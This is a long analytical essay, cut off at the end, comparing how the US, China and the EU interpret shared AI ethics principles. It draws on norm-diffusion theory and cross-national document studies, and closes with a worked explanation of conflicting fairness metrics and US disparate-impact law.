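Vague wording, disagreement between the parties, and deliberate vagueness are three different things. Two engineers who write that brakes must be "reliable" might agree on what that means and, if asked, name the same failure rate. Countries A and B could publish their hiring rules in exact language and still disagree. Drafters who agree on everything might leave a term vague on purpose because they expect the technology to change.

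The claims also need different evidence. Anyone can read a text and see that it is vague. To show that the parties disagree, someone has to put the same case to each of them and get different answers. To show intent, it helps to have an earlier, firmer draft and to know who weakened it. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the EU guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He has evidence of intent for the red lines, but it doesn't show that anyone made "fairness" vague on purpose.

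Principles can also stop influencing decisions without anyone planning it, though from outside this would look much like bad faith. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, a qualitative study of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, Frimpong (2026) argues that ethics reviewers can keep their formal role but lose their influence because of competition to release products.

### Whether institutions matter more than wording

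One reply to Mittelstadt is that medicine's principles are just as vague, since a doctor gets no more guidance from "beneficence" than an engineer gets from "fairness". Bowker and Atkinson point out that reviews of medical education keep finding no agreed definition of "professionalism", and that "competence" is contested too. Examiners still decide whether trainees are competent, as their job requires. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) describes something similar in politics, where people argue, negotiate and vote until they have a working idea of justice that they can write into law.

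This reply is right about the wording, but it doesn't answer most of Mittelstadt's argument, because his four differences concern the people and institutions around the principles. He also recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and admits that principlism has not been "an unqualified success" even in medicine. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that a contested word can guide conduct if some body has the authority to specify what it requires and does so, rather than the broader claim that vague principles are useless.

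Having the authority is not enough. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a multinational with more than 50 business units and a single charter that committed all of them to fairness, privacy and explainability. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance, and teams were unsure which measures applied to their work. Head office was still developing a way to check compliance. The researchers relied on interviews and documents and did not test the models, but the case suggests that even colleagues under one charter will apply it differently if nobody specifies what it requires and enforces it.

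### Which of the four gaps have narrowed

Legal accountability has improved the most since 2019, at least in the EU. Eight of the AI Act's nine bans took effect in February 2025, and enforcement of the rules then in force began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The Act also regulates companies and their systems but does not license individual developers, so the gap in professional accountability remains.

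Methods for turning principles into practice have improved less. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply. Outside auditors can certify a company's management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. Certification can show that the company has a procedure for dealing with fairness, but it doesn't settle what fairness requires. Software toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn have the same limit, since they calculate measures of fairness but developers have to choose among them.

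AI practitioners show little sign yet of a shared professional culture. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, practitioners generally began with a vague idea of fairness and then defined it in different ways. Some talked about the data and the outcomes, some about the model's accuracy for different groups, and others about responsible conduct in general. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) found similarly varied definitions in industry publications, with general definitions more common than ones a team could put into practice.

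The gap in aims has barely changed. The AI Act requires companies to document, test and supervise their systems, but it does not make them fiduciaries of the people those systems are used to assess. A bank's software supplier in Europe will still work for the bank, even though it will soon have far more rules to follow than it did in 2019.

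## The view that meaning is settled as norms spread

Defenders and critics of the AI principles mostly argue about whether the governments and companies behind the texts agreed when they wrote them. Political scientists who study norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, have reason to doubt that anyone can answer this yet. They think people work out much of a norm's meaning while adopting it, for example when officials draft a law or a company challenges one in court. If so, comparing documents from 2019 can't show whether two countries agree about fairness, because neither had finished deciding what it meant by the word.

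Palladino's coding of AI ethics documents in *The AI ethical network and its implementation* gives an idea of how much they left undecided. It covered both general principles and the requirements that would satisfy each one. Transparency appeared in 88.5% of the documents, but access to data and code in only 13.1%. Human control appeared in 49.2%, and none of the four requirements under it, such as letting people opt out, reached 25%. These gaps could be decisions that nobody had made yet as easily as the hidden disagreement a critic would see in them.

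### The norm life cycle

The best-known model of how norms spread is the life cycle that Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998. In the first stage, emergence, people with strong convictions, called "norm entrepreneurs", try to persuade governments to accept a new norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found the Red Cross and campaigned for a treaty to protect wounded soldiers and medical staff.

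If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and begins to cascade. States then adopt it quickly, even without much pressure at home, because they want other governments and their own citizens to think well of them. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted them. Women's suffrage is their main example. It took from 1848 to 1930 for 20 states, about a third of those that then existed, to give women the vote, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Which states join also matters. A ban on land mines, for instance, gains more when a country that makes them joins than when one that doesn't make them does.

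By this measure, the AI principles were well past their tipping point in 2021, when UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation together, three years before the EU passed its AI Act. But it is hard to say what those states adopted. Historians can date women's suffrage in each country because women either can vote or can't, but nobody can date the year in which a country adopted fairness in AI.

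The model does allow for vagueness. States usually write a norm into specific rules before or during the cascade, and these rules clarify what counts as a violation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did this in part. It turned transparency into a duty to give users enough information to interpret a high-risk system's output, but on risk it required companies to reduce dangers to a level "judged acceptable" and left most of the judging to them.

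On this view, a vague norm that spreads quickly should become more precise or have little effect. Several scholars expect clear and specific norms to work better than ambiguous ones. Others find that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the causal chain leading to the victim is short. The principle that AI should be fair fits neither description well.

### Four reasons to adopt a norm

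Governments may adopt the same norm for different reasons. *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics* (Harrison, 2024) uses four standard mechanisms of diffusion, taken from the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi. In coercion, a powerful state or lender makes the norm a condition of something the government wants. In competition, the government hopes to attract or keep business. In learning, it has looked at the results elsewhere and expects similar ones. In emulation, it adopts the norm because doing so seems proper, whatever the results.

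These reasons should affect how much of the original meaning survives. Suppose a government is considering a foreign rule on fairness in hiring software:

| Mechanism | Why the government adopts the rule | What it will probably copy |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A trading partner insists on it | Whatever the partner checks |
| Competition | Its software firms want to sell abroad | Whatever foreign buyers and regulators require |
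| Learning | The rule reduced discrimination elsewhere | The parts that seemed to work |
| Emulation | Respectable governments have such a rule | The wording, and perhaps little else |

Learning takes time and requires some idea of what success would look like. A vague norm that spreads within two or three years is therefore more likely to have done so through one of the other three mechanisms, which give governments less reason to copy what the norm achieves in practice.

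### Localisation

Early research on norms mostly focused on Western campaigners and treated resistance to them as a moral failing. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread*, looked instead at the people receiving new ideas, starting with the early rulers of Southeast Asia. According to the historians Acharya draws on, these rulers sought out Indian ideas that could strengthen their authority. They borrowed the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign but kept the local belief that a ruler had innate spiritual energy.

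Localisation is Acharya's term for how local people attach a foreign norm to something they already believe and drop the parts that don't fit. They are more likely to do this when their own norms are strong but seem inadequate for a new problem, and when the people recommending the foreign norm have a good local reputation and don't look like agents of a foreign power.

If a local norm has already lost support, a foreign one may replace it completely. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded partly because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve the position of women. A 1930s campaign against female circumcision in Kenya failed because nationalists considered the practice part of their culture.

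Acharya tested the idea on ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which received two proposals in the 1990s. One was "common security", an idea from Cold War Europe, renamed "cooperative security". After some argument, ASEAN began formal security talks among its members and became the anchor of a new security body for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other proposal, "flexible engagement", would have loosened the rule against members interfering in each other's internal affairs. It had also been adapted for the region, but it led only to some weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that the first proposal had more effect because local leaders could fit it to ASEAN's existing norms and use it to raise the organisation's standing, whereas the second threatened a norm they valued.

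A vague norm is easy to localise because there is little to prune. Countries are therefore likely to adopt it quickly and end up with different versions, depending on their existing beliefs. A government that had spent decades developing its poorer provinces might well attach "AI should be fair" to that policy, and China's use of "controllable" may have a similar history. Unlike the life cycle model, this model gives no reason to expect the versions to merge. It also doesn't imply bad faith, since a government may sincerely accept a norm because it has found a version that suits it.

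### Norms that keep changing

In *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, Krook and True (2012) object that the usual models treat adoption as dynamic but the norm itself as fixed. They see norms as processes that continue to change after they emerge. On this view, vagueness helps a norm spread because governments with different purposes can each interpret it in their own way. This is compatible with the finding that specific norms work better, since vagueness could help a norm win signatures but weaken it afterwards.

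Krook and True draw their evidence from two United Nations norms on gender equality. One calls for a balance of women and men among decision-makers. The other, gender mainstreaming, calls for officials to consider how every policy affects each sex. Krook and True found that the norms came from separate policy areas, converged briefly in the mid-1990s and then developed largely apart, often in tension with each other. Someone who compared documents in 1995 might have thought that a single norm was forming. The reviews of AI guidelines rely heavily on texts from 2017 to 2019, so the agreement they found could also be temporary.

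Other scholars study contestation, or open dispute over what a norm means or when it applies. True and Wiener (2019) examined the UN's agenda on women, peace and security, which began with a Security Council resolution in 2000, and concluded that such disputes both shape norms and are shaped by them. Mali's peace negotiations show how a dispute can advance a norm. Women who demanded a place in the talks met widespread resistance, but pressure often brought concessions. Participants also argued about how, when and which women should take part, and those who argued about which women to invite had accepted that some should be included.

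Even outright rejection can help define a norm. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* points out that governments that reject a norm almost always explain why, and that the explanation gives the norm a particular meaning. A government that refused to let foreign auditors inspect its AI systems "in the name of transparency" would show what it thought transparency required.

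On this account, a vague norm that spreads quickly should cause more disputes as people start to apply it, and those disputes are a better sign than an absence of disputes. They may not end in agreement, though, especially between China and the United States, because no court can decide for both countries what fairness in AI requires.

### Adoption without practice

Sociologists who study what they call world society instead asked why countries with such different needs and resources have such similar ministries, laws and official goals. They argue that governments copy a shared picture of a modern state, whether or not they can act on it. They call it decoupling when a government formally adopts a norm but leaves its practice unchanged.

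A government could publish an AI ethics charter, appoint a council to promote it and keep buying the same untested software for its benefits office. The government might be cynical, or nobody in the benefits office might know how to test software. Either way, decoupling predicts that a vague norm will spread fast and produce very similar texts with little change in conduct. Researchers have tested this idea at length on human rights treaties.

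Decoupling and localisation can look alike from abroad because in both cases local practice doesn't match the international text. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the government acts differently under its own version of the norm. For example, if its fairness policy promises AI services for poor provinces, those services should be opening, and officials should have to explain themselves if they aren't.

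### What the research on AI has found

Harrison tried to identify how AI norms had apparently spread from the EU to the United States. The study compares official AI documents that the two published between January 2018 and August 2023, along with the OECD principles and papers from a joint EU–US council. An early American executive order was mainly about technological leadership. By January 2023, a federal framework for managing AI risks listed the characteristics of "trustworthy AI", and all but one of its terms also appeared in the EU's definition. The United States had also taken up the idea of sorting AI systems by risk, though it had no binding law like the one the EU was preparing.

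Harrison rejected coercion as an explanation after finding no sign that the EU had pressured the United States, and rejected learning because no American document described the EU's policy as a success worth copying. Harrison accepted emulation because American officials appealed to human rights and shared values, and competition because they wrote that public trust would speed up the adoption of AI and help the country lead.

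This evidence is weaker than Harrison's term for it, "smoking gun", suggests. None of the documents states that the United States changed its approach to match the EU's. American officials could have written about rights and trust without considering the EU, or both sides could have read the same researchers. Harrison acknowledges that official papers may not reveal motives and that a study of two governments can miss other influences. The study also measures alignment largely by matching terms, so it is good evidence that American vocabulary moved towards Europe's but much weaker evidence about whether obligations did too.

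Harrison treats each government as a single adopter, which may be too simple. In *Different fields, different appropriateness?*, Zhang (2025) asks how China forms a position on AI governance before presenting it abroad. Zhang chose China as a "least-likely" case, where differences between policy fields would be especially surprising, and still found different ideas of appropriate governance in security, technology and diplomacy. These ideas depended on the issues at stake and on who dominated each field. Meaning therefore has to be settled within a government as well as between governments. If Chinese diplomats sign a principle on human control, security officials may not understand it in the same way.

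China also promotes its own norms. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, analysed documents from 2010 to 2023 and interviewed Chinese officials and experts in July 2023. They found that China spreads its cyberspace norms by drawing other states into shared practices and offering them positive incentives. It works mostly through existing regional and international forums, and Chen and Gao consider its ambition and ability to overturn the present system modest. Their conclusions may not hold for AI, where the technology and the companies involved are partly different.

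Their way of analysing norms is still useful for AI. Following earlier work, they treat a norm as a loose cluster of a problem, a value and a behaviour. In these terms, the lending law and the provincial programme described earlier share only the value.

The bodies that write technical standards settle some of the detail. *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, a master's thesis by Tripathi (2025), concludes that coalitions of democracies have put language on fundamental rights into most new AI standards, while proposals closer to authoritarian preferences persist in areas such as surveillance. Tripathi sees a risk that two rival sets of standards will develop. Meanings could then converge within each bloc but diverge between blocs, which the simple life cycle doesn't anticipate. The thesis relies on public documents, without interviews, and many standards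 negotiations take place in private.

Southeast Asia offers a newer test of localisation. In 2024 ASEAN published a guide to AI ethics whose seven principles draw on UNESCO's and the OECD's. The guide is voluntary and leaves national laws alone, in line with ASEAN's emphasis on consensus and non-interference. Smerchuar (2026), in *Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks*, compared the guide with policy documents from Singapore, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand. All four countries had adopted the core principles, but their arrangements for carrying them out differed widely. On accountability, for example, Smerchuar rated Singapore "strong", Vietnam "moderate", and Indonesia and Thailand "emerging".

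Smerchuar describes this as convergence on norms alongside divergence in implementation. The pattern is consistent with localisation, but it is also consistent with decoupling or a shortage of trained staff, and qualitative ratings of policy documents can't separate these explanations. The ratings also don't show whether Indonesia and Thailand are catching up with Singapore or developing in a different direction. To find out, someone would have to follow one principle in each country from the declaration to the law to the first enforcement decisions, recording changes in the wording separately from changes in the duties.

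### What the three views predict

This third view risks explaining every possible outcome. If countries' meanings converge, that is internalisation. If they stay different, that is localisation, and if nothing happens, that is decoupling. To be testable, the view should at least predict in advance that meanings change after adoption, and that they converge mainly where governments keep dealing with the same disputes through a shared institution. It would be in doubt if each country's understanding of fairness stayed the same through years of lawmaking and argument, or if meanings converged just as fast without such an institution.

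The table gives a simplified version of each view, since few of the scholars behind them would accept every entry without qualification.

| Question | The agreement is real and useful | Shared words hide disagreement | Meaning is settled as norms spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do meanings match across documents? | Broadly, with differences in detail and emphasis | No, beyond a bare minimum | It is too early to tell from documents |
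| Do they match in law? | Often, even where the reasons differ | Rarely, because drafting exposes the disagreement | Where governments copy each other's rules closely, but less where they localise them |
| Do they draw closer over time? | Yes, as lawmakers build on a common starting point | No, unless someone has the authority to choose one meaning | Within shared institutions, yes; elsewhere they may drift apart |
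| Do declarations lead to binding and effective treaties? | Often, because they prepare the ground | Seldom, and the treaties that result stay vague | Sometimes, after long dispute, but states may sign without changing what they do |

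## Comparisons of American, Chinese and European documents

The three views differ on whether documents that share a principle also mean the same thing by it. Counting principles could not settle this, partly because so few of the counted documents came from China. Other researchers have since compared American, Chinese and European texts, reading some in the original languages.

### Forty-four American and Chinese documents

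In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for subjects that American and Chinese officials could usefully discuss. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They picked out 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and labelled each by the risk it discussed, the way of governing AI it proposed, or both.

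They then graded how closely the two countries' passages on each subject agreed. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there was some common understanding but also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
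| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

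Overlap was at least moderate on seven of the eight risks, but weak on five of the 13 ways of governing AI. The two ways with strong overlap, holding consultations and using AI for safety, require little of any particular company. The contrast is clearest on transparency, where both countries worry that users know too little about AI systems but overlap only weakly on getting developers to disclose information. Siddiqui and colleagues list the weak areas without discussing them, so it isn't clear what the two countries disagree about on disclosure or liability.

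China and the United States both test models for chemical hazards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A chatbot that repeated dangerous facts from a school textbook might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. A model that helped an expert solve a difficult production problem might fail the American test but pass the Chinese one, if it produced no text that a filter would recognise as prohibited.

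American and Chinese reporting rules also covered different systems. The American order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. China requires providers to file their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A news app with a small recommendation algorithm could therefore have to register in China despite being far below the American threshold. A company that kept a model above that threshold for its own research would have had to report it in the United States, but the model might not count as a service in China.

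Some of these contrasts are out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025. The Chinese institute later renamed its content category "bottom lines/red lines". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), observers have seen "closer convergence" with American practice in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations.

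The sample also affects the result. Federal executive documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. Much of the study therefore compares what the American government wanted with what Chinese companies wrote about themselves. The weak result on privacy may be partly due to the exclusion of China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, which the study left out because it is not specific to AI. Two researchers graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not report how often they had disagreed. Another team might well draw the line between "moderate" and "weak" differently, since it is a matter of judgement.

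### A hedge added in translation

Four years earlier, in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne had compared the EU expert group's guidelines with China's 2019 Governance Principles and found the European wording firmer. In the EU text, AI "must be fair", whereas in the Chinese text developers are asked to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". They also read the Chinese principle on privacy as protecting people from companies, and the European one as protecting them from the state as well.

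The contrast on fairness mostly disappears in the Chinese original. Fung and Etienne cited an English version, China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the words "as much as possible". The original, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), has no such phrase, and Stanford DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders the clause as "eliminate bias and discrimination". The original does call for doing this through continuous improvements in technology and management, which may explain the newspaper's qualification.

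The EU guidelines are also qualified: they call for removing discriminatory bias "where possible" when data is collected. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* reproduces this wording. It would be just as mistaken to conclude from comparing that sentence with the Chinese original that China had the stricter rule, because neither text sets a threshold or names anyone to judge whether a developer has done enough.

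The Chinese principle on privacy opposes theft, leaks and other "illegal" collection of personal information by anyone, and mentions neither companies nor the state. How much it protects people from the government therefore depends on what the law allows the government to collect. Fung and Etienne may well be right that China and Europe differ here, but the evidence would have to come from the two legal systems.

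The Chinese text also separates two ideas that could both be called fairness. Its fairness principle covers equal opportunity and discrimination, while the next principle, on inclusion and sharing, covers narrowing regional disparities. On this point, China's actual fairness principle is closer to the lending law described earlier than to the provincial programme.

### Culture, politics and institutions

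Fung and Etienne trace the differences to Confucian ideas behind the Chinese principles and Enlightenment ideas behind the European ones. The first Chinese principle, "harmony and friendliness", lends this some support. It includes harmony between humans and machines, and none of the EU's four principles resembles it. But Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe social harmony as a goal that Chinese regulators actively pursue, so the word "harmony" may reflect current policy as much as ancient philosophy.

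Culture is less useful for explaining why Europe and the United States differ, since both were shaped by the Enlightenment. It also changes too slowly to explain why American policy shifted when a new president took office. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU regulates AI systems as products, which companies must assess before sale, while the United States regulates conduct, mostly by enforcing the law afterwards.

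Many details of the rules come from bargaining rather than from philosophical traditions. The EU's AI Act began as a product safety law, and according to Chun and colleagues, the European Parliament added fundamental rights to it despite pressure from the Commission. The Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, reportedly a compromise between proposals of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. In China, mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks also work out the details of rules through rounds of negotiation.

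Politics could also explain the difference on privacy, since a one-party government has good reason not to adopt principles that restrict its own surveillance, whatever its philosophical heritage. Japan helps separate this explanation from Fung and Etienne's because it has both a long Confucian tradition and a democratic government. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* This fits the political explanation better than Fung and Etienne's, although one signature is weak evidence and Japan may have signed to stand with its allies.

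Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the EU, the United States and China regulate different things when they regulate AI. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system whose performance needs to improve, and China treats it as part of the infrastructure that keeps society stable. They conclude that technical adjustments alone cannot bring the three regulatory approaches into line.

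The evidence comes from the words that appear near "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. Each pair of words has a score for how much more often the two appear within the same 15-word stretch than chance would predict, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means always together. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.383). In the Chinese texts, the word most strongly associated with *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242).

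The American result is much weaker than it looks, because it seems to rest on one place where "robustness" and "safety" appear side by side. The method moves a 15-word window through the text one word at a time, so a single mention of a word falls inside 15 windows. In the published counts, "robustness" falls inside exactly 15 windows, and 14 of them also contain "safety". By the same calculation, the Chinese texts mention stability about nine times and the EU texts mention health at least 65 times, so the European result is better supported. Some of the Chinese result comes from language, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

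Even with better data, word patterns could show only that the texts differ, which a cultural explanation would also predict. The bargaining over the AI Act and the sudden change in American policy are better evidence that institutions and politics explain the differences. Culture may still influence which values governments mention first.

### Whether agreement thins as texts approach obligations

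Several comparisons suggest that agreement weakens as texts become more specific. *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) analysed eleven sets of AI rules from around the world and found that governments imposed different requirements to carry out each principle. On transparency, for example, *AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) reports that governments share the concerns that people may not realise they are dealing with AI and may be unable to find out what its decisions are based on, but choose different rules to address them.

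*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Eleven had provisions in all four of the areas it examined. But ten had no binding provisions, and the EU and Brazil together had more than half of the 85 binding provisions. The rules also differed in what triggered a duty and who owed it. Much of the apparent agreement was about which subjects to cover and which institutions to use.

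The pattern is consistent, but the studies' methods could explain some of it. Siddiqui and colleagues compared worries about AI with ways of governing it, so they didn't trace any one principle from a declaration into law. Their governance categories are also fairly narrow, and Rudschies and colleagues had already shown that agreement can fall when reviewers divide a broad category into smaller ones. A country may also lack a binding rule because it hasn't legislated yet, not because it disagrees with countries that have.

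The vocabulary also changes when principles become law. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 13 documents from the EU and other international bodies, using hand coding and software that groups related words into topics. They found that "accountability" was prominent in the EU expert group's work but less so in the AI Act and its guidelines, where terms such as compliance and enforcement replaced it. Someone counting mentions of principles could therefore conclude that the EU was losing interest in accountability just as it gave companies legal duties. Similarly, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* reports that binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in Chinese documents, which measures emphasis but not what the legislation requires.

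A better test here, as in Southeast Asia, would be to follow one principle from declaration to enforcement. At each stage, readers would separately answer the five questions that give a principle its operational meaning, without knowing which country had written the text if the researchers could hide it. The researchers would report how often the readers' answers matched. If the answers for different countries grew further apart from one stage to the next, that would be good evidence that the countries agree less as a principle moves toward enforcement.

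### Whether proof of compliance carries over

For companies that sell AI abroad, a more practical question is whether evidence that satisfies one government will satisfy another. The answer helps determine whether the companies' obligations are compatible.

*Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) finds that such evidence is "rarely portable or machine-checkable" across the EU, the United States and China. ("FAIR" stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, and does not refer to fairness.) The paper compares the rules for three uses of AI: a robotic arm that reads patients' brain signals to help them recover movement, debt collection using a central bank's digital currency, and allocating scarce computing time among researchers.

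The robotic arm would need approval in all three places. In the EU, an independent body would have to assess whether it met the rules, including mandatory rules on bias. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration would review it as a medical device, but guidance on fairness would be voluntary. China would require approval from its medical products regulator and, in some cases, a separate review of the algorithm. Evidence prepared for the European rules on bias might have no obvious place in the American application.

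Sharma and colleagues list the same international standard for medical electrical equipment under both the EU and the United States, and Chinese equivalents under China. The arm's electrical tests could therefore be easier to reuse across jurisdictions than its tests for bias. The study covers only three cases, relies on secondary sources for Chinese enforcement, and proposes its own format for compliance records as a solution.

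Even within one market, companies have to describe the same work in several ways. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), whose author works for a company that makes compliance tools, compares the AI Act with the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the voluntary American framework for AI risk. All three cover risk management, but they use different terms and call for different evidence. Better software could reduce some of the paperwork, but it can't help when one regulator wants proof of something that another never asks about.

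*SCITUS* (2026) gives more reason for hope. It mapped 127 requirements from five jurisdictions, including Canada's federal government, Ontario, Quebec and Alberta, and found that many which looked different served the same functions. For instance, a company could satisfy several of them by setting up one AI governance committee. This is evidence that a company can meet differently worded requirements together. But the Canadian jurisdictions share a supreme court, and a committee is among the easier things to agree on. Grouping requirements by function can also hide differences in what the committee has to decide, much as the reviewers' broad categories did.

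*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that if European and international standards bodies adopt each other's work, some evidence of compliance could carry over to the United States or China. China's mandatory standards would still add national requirements.

None of these studies directly tested whether obligations differ by giving regulators in two jurisdictions the same file on the same system and asking what else they needed. If the regulators asked only for a translation or a local laboratory's approval, their obligations would be closer than the paperwork suggests. If one of them wanted a different measure of bias, or said that bias was another agency's responsibility, the obligations themselves would differ.

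## Whether fairness means the same duty in different legal systems

Fairness is a good principle to compare across legal systems because the United States, the EU and China all have binding rules on it. Lawmakers first have to decide how to measure fairness, and the common measures usually conflict.

### How the measures conflict

Suppose an employer uses software to select job applicants, and someone later finds out which applicants were qualified. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants the software selects. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the software selects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it selects.

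People have proposed equality between groups on each of these measures as a definition of fairness. The best-known dispute over these definitions concerned COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The software's maker replied, also correctly, that the label was about equally precise for both groups.

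Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how, using an identity in which p is the share of a group that has the predicted trait:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In the hiring case, p is the share of applicants who are qualified, and the software selects 1−FNR of them, so correct selections make up p(1−FNR) of all applicants. Multiplying this by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the share of all applicants selected by mistake, and dividing by 1−p gives the mistakes as a share of unqualified applicants. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and the false negative rate were equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high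 as for white defendants.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. In group A, 500 are qualified, and the software selects 500 people, of whom 400 are qualified. In group B, 200 are qualified, and it selects 200, of whom 160 are qualified. Precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group. But the false positive rate is 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 5% in group B (40 of 800), so an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected.

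The selection rates are 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.40. Under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Software that made no mistakes would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, so its ratio would also be 0.40.

The employer could change the software in several ways:

| Design | Selected from A (qualified) | Selected from B (qualified) | Selection ratio | Precision, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
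|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 (400) | 200 (160) | 0.40 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% |
| Equal error rates | 500 (400) | 320 (160) | 0.64 | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| More from B | 500 (400) | 400 (at most 200) | 0.80 | 80%, at most 50% | 80%, at most 100% | 20%, at least 25% |
| Fewer from A | 250 (200) | 200 (160) | 0.80 | 80%, 80% | 40%, 80% | 10%, 5% |

If the employer keeps selecting 500 people from group A, it has to select 400 from group B to reach 0.8. Only 200 people in group B are qualified, so precision there can't exceed 50%. Selecting fewer people from group A keeps precision at 80% for both, but then a qualified applicant from group A is half as likely to be selected as a qualified applicant from group B.

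Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that estimate probabilities. It concerns three fairness conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability in both groups, people who have the trait should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the trait is equally common in both groups. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the trait is nearly as common in one group as in the other. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the software with a recruiter wouldn't avoid the problem.

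The arithmetic depends on knowing who is qualified. Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and their definition of a good candidate may itself be disputed. If they require ten unbroken years of work, fewer women will qualify. Even if software predicted perfectly who meets that requirement, the requirement could still be unfair.

### The United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performance in the jobs, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.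 Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and they call intentional discrimination disparate treatment.

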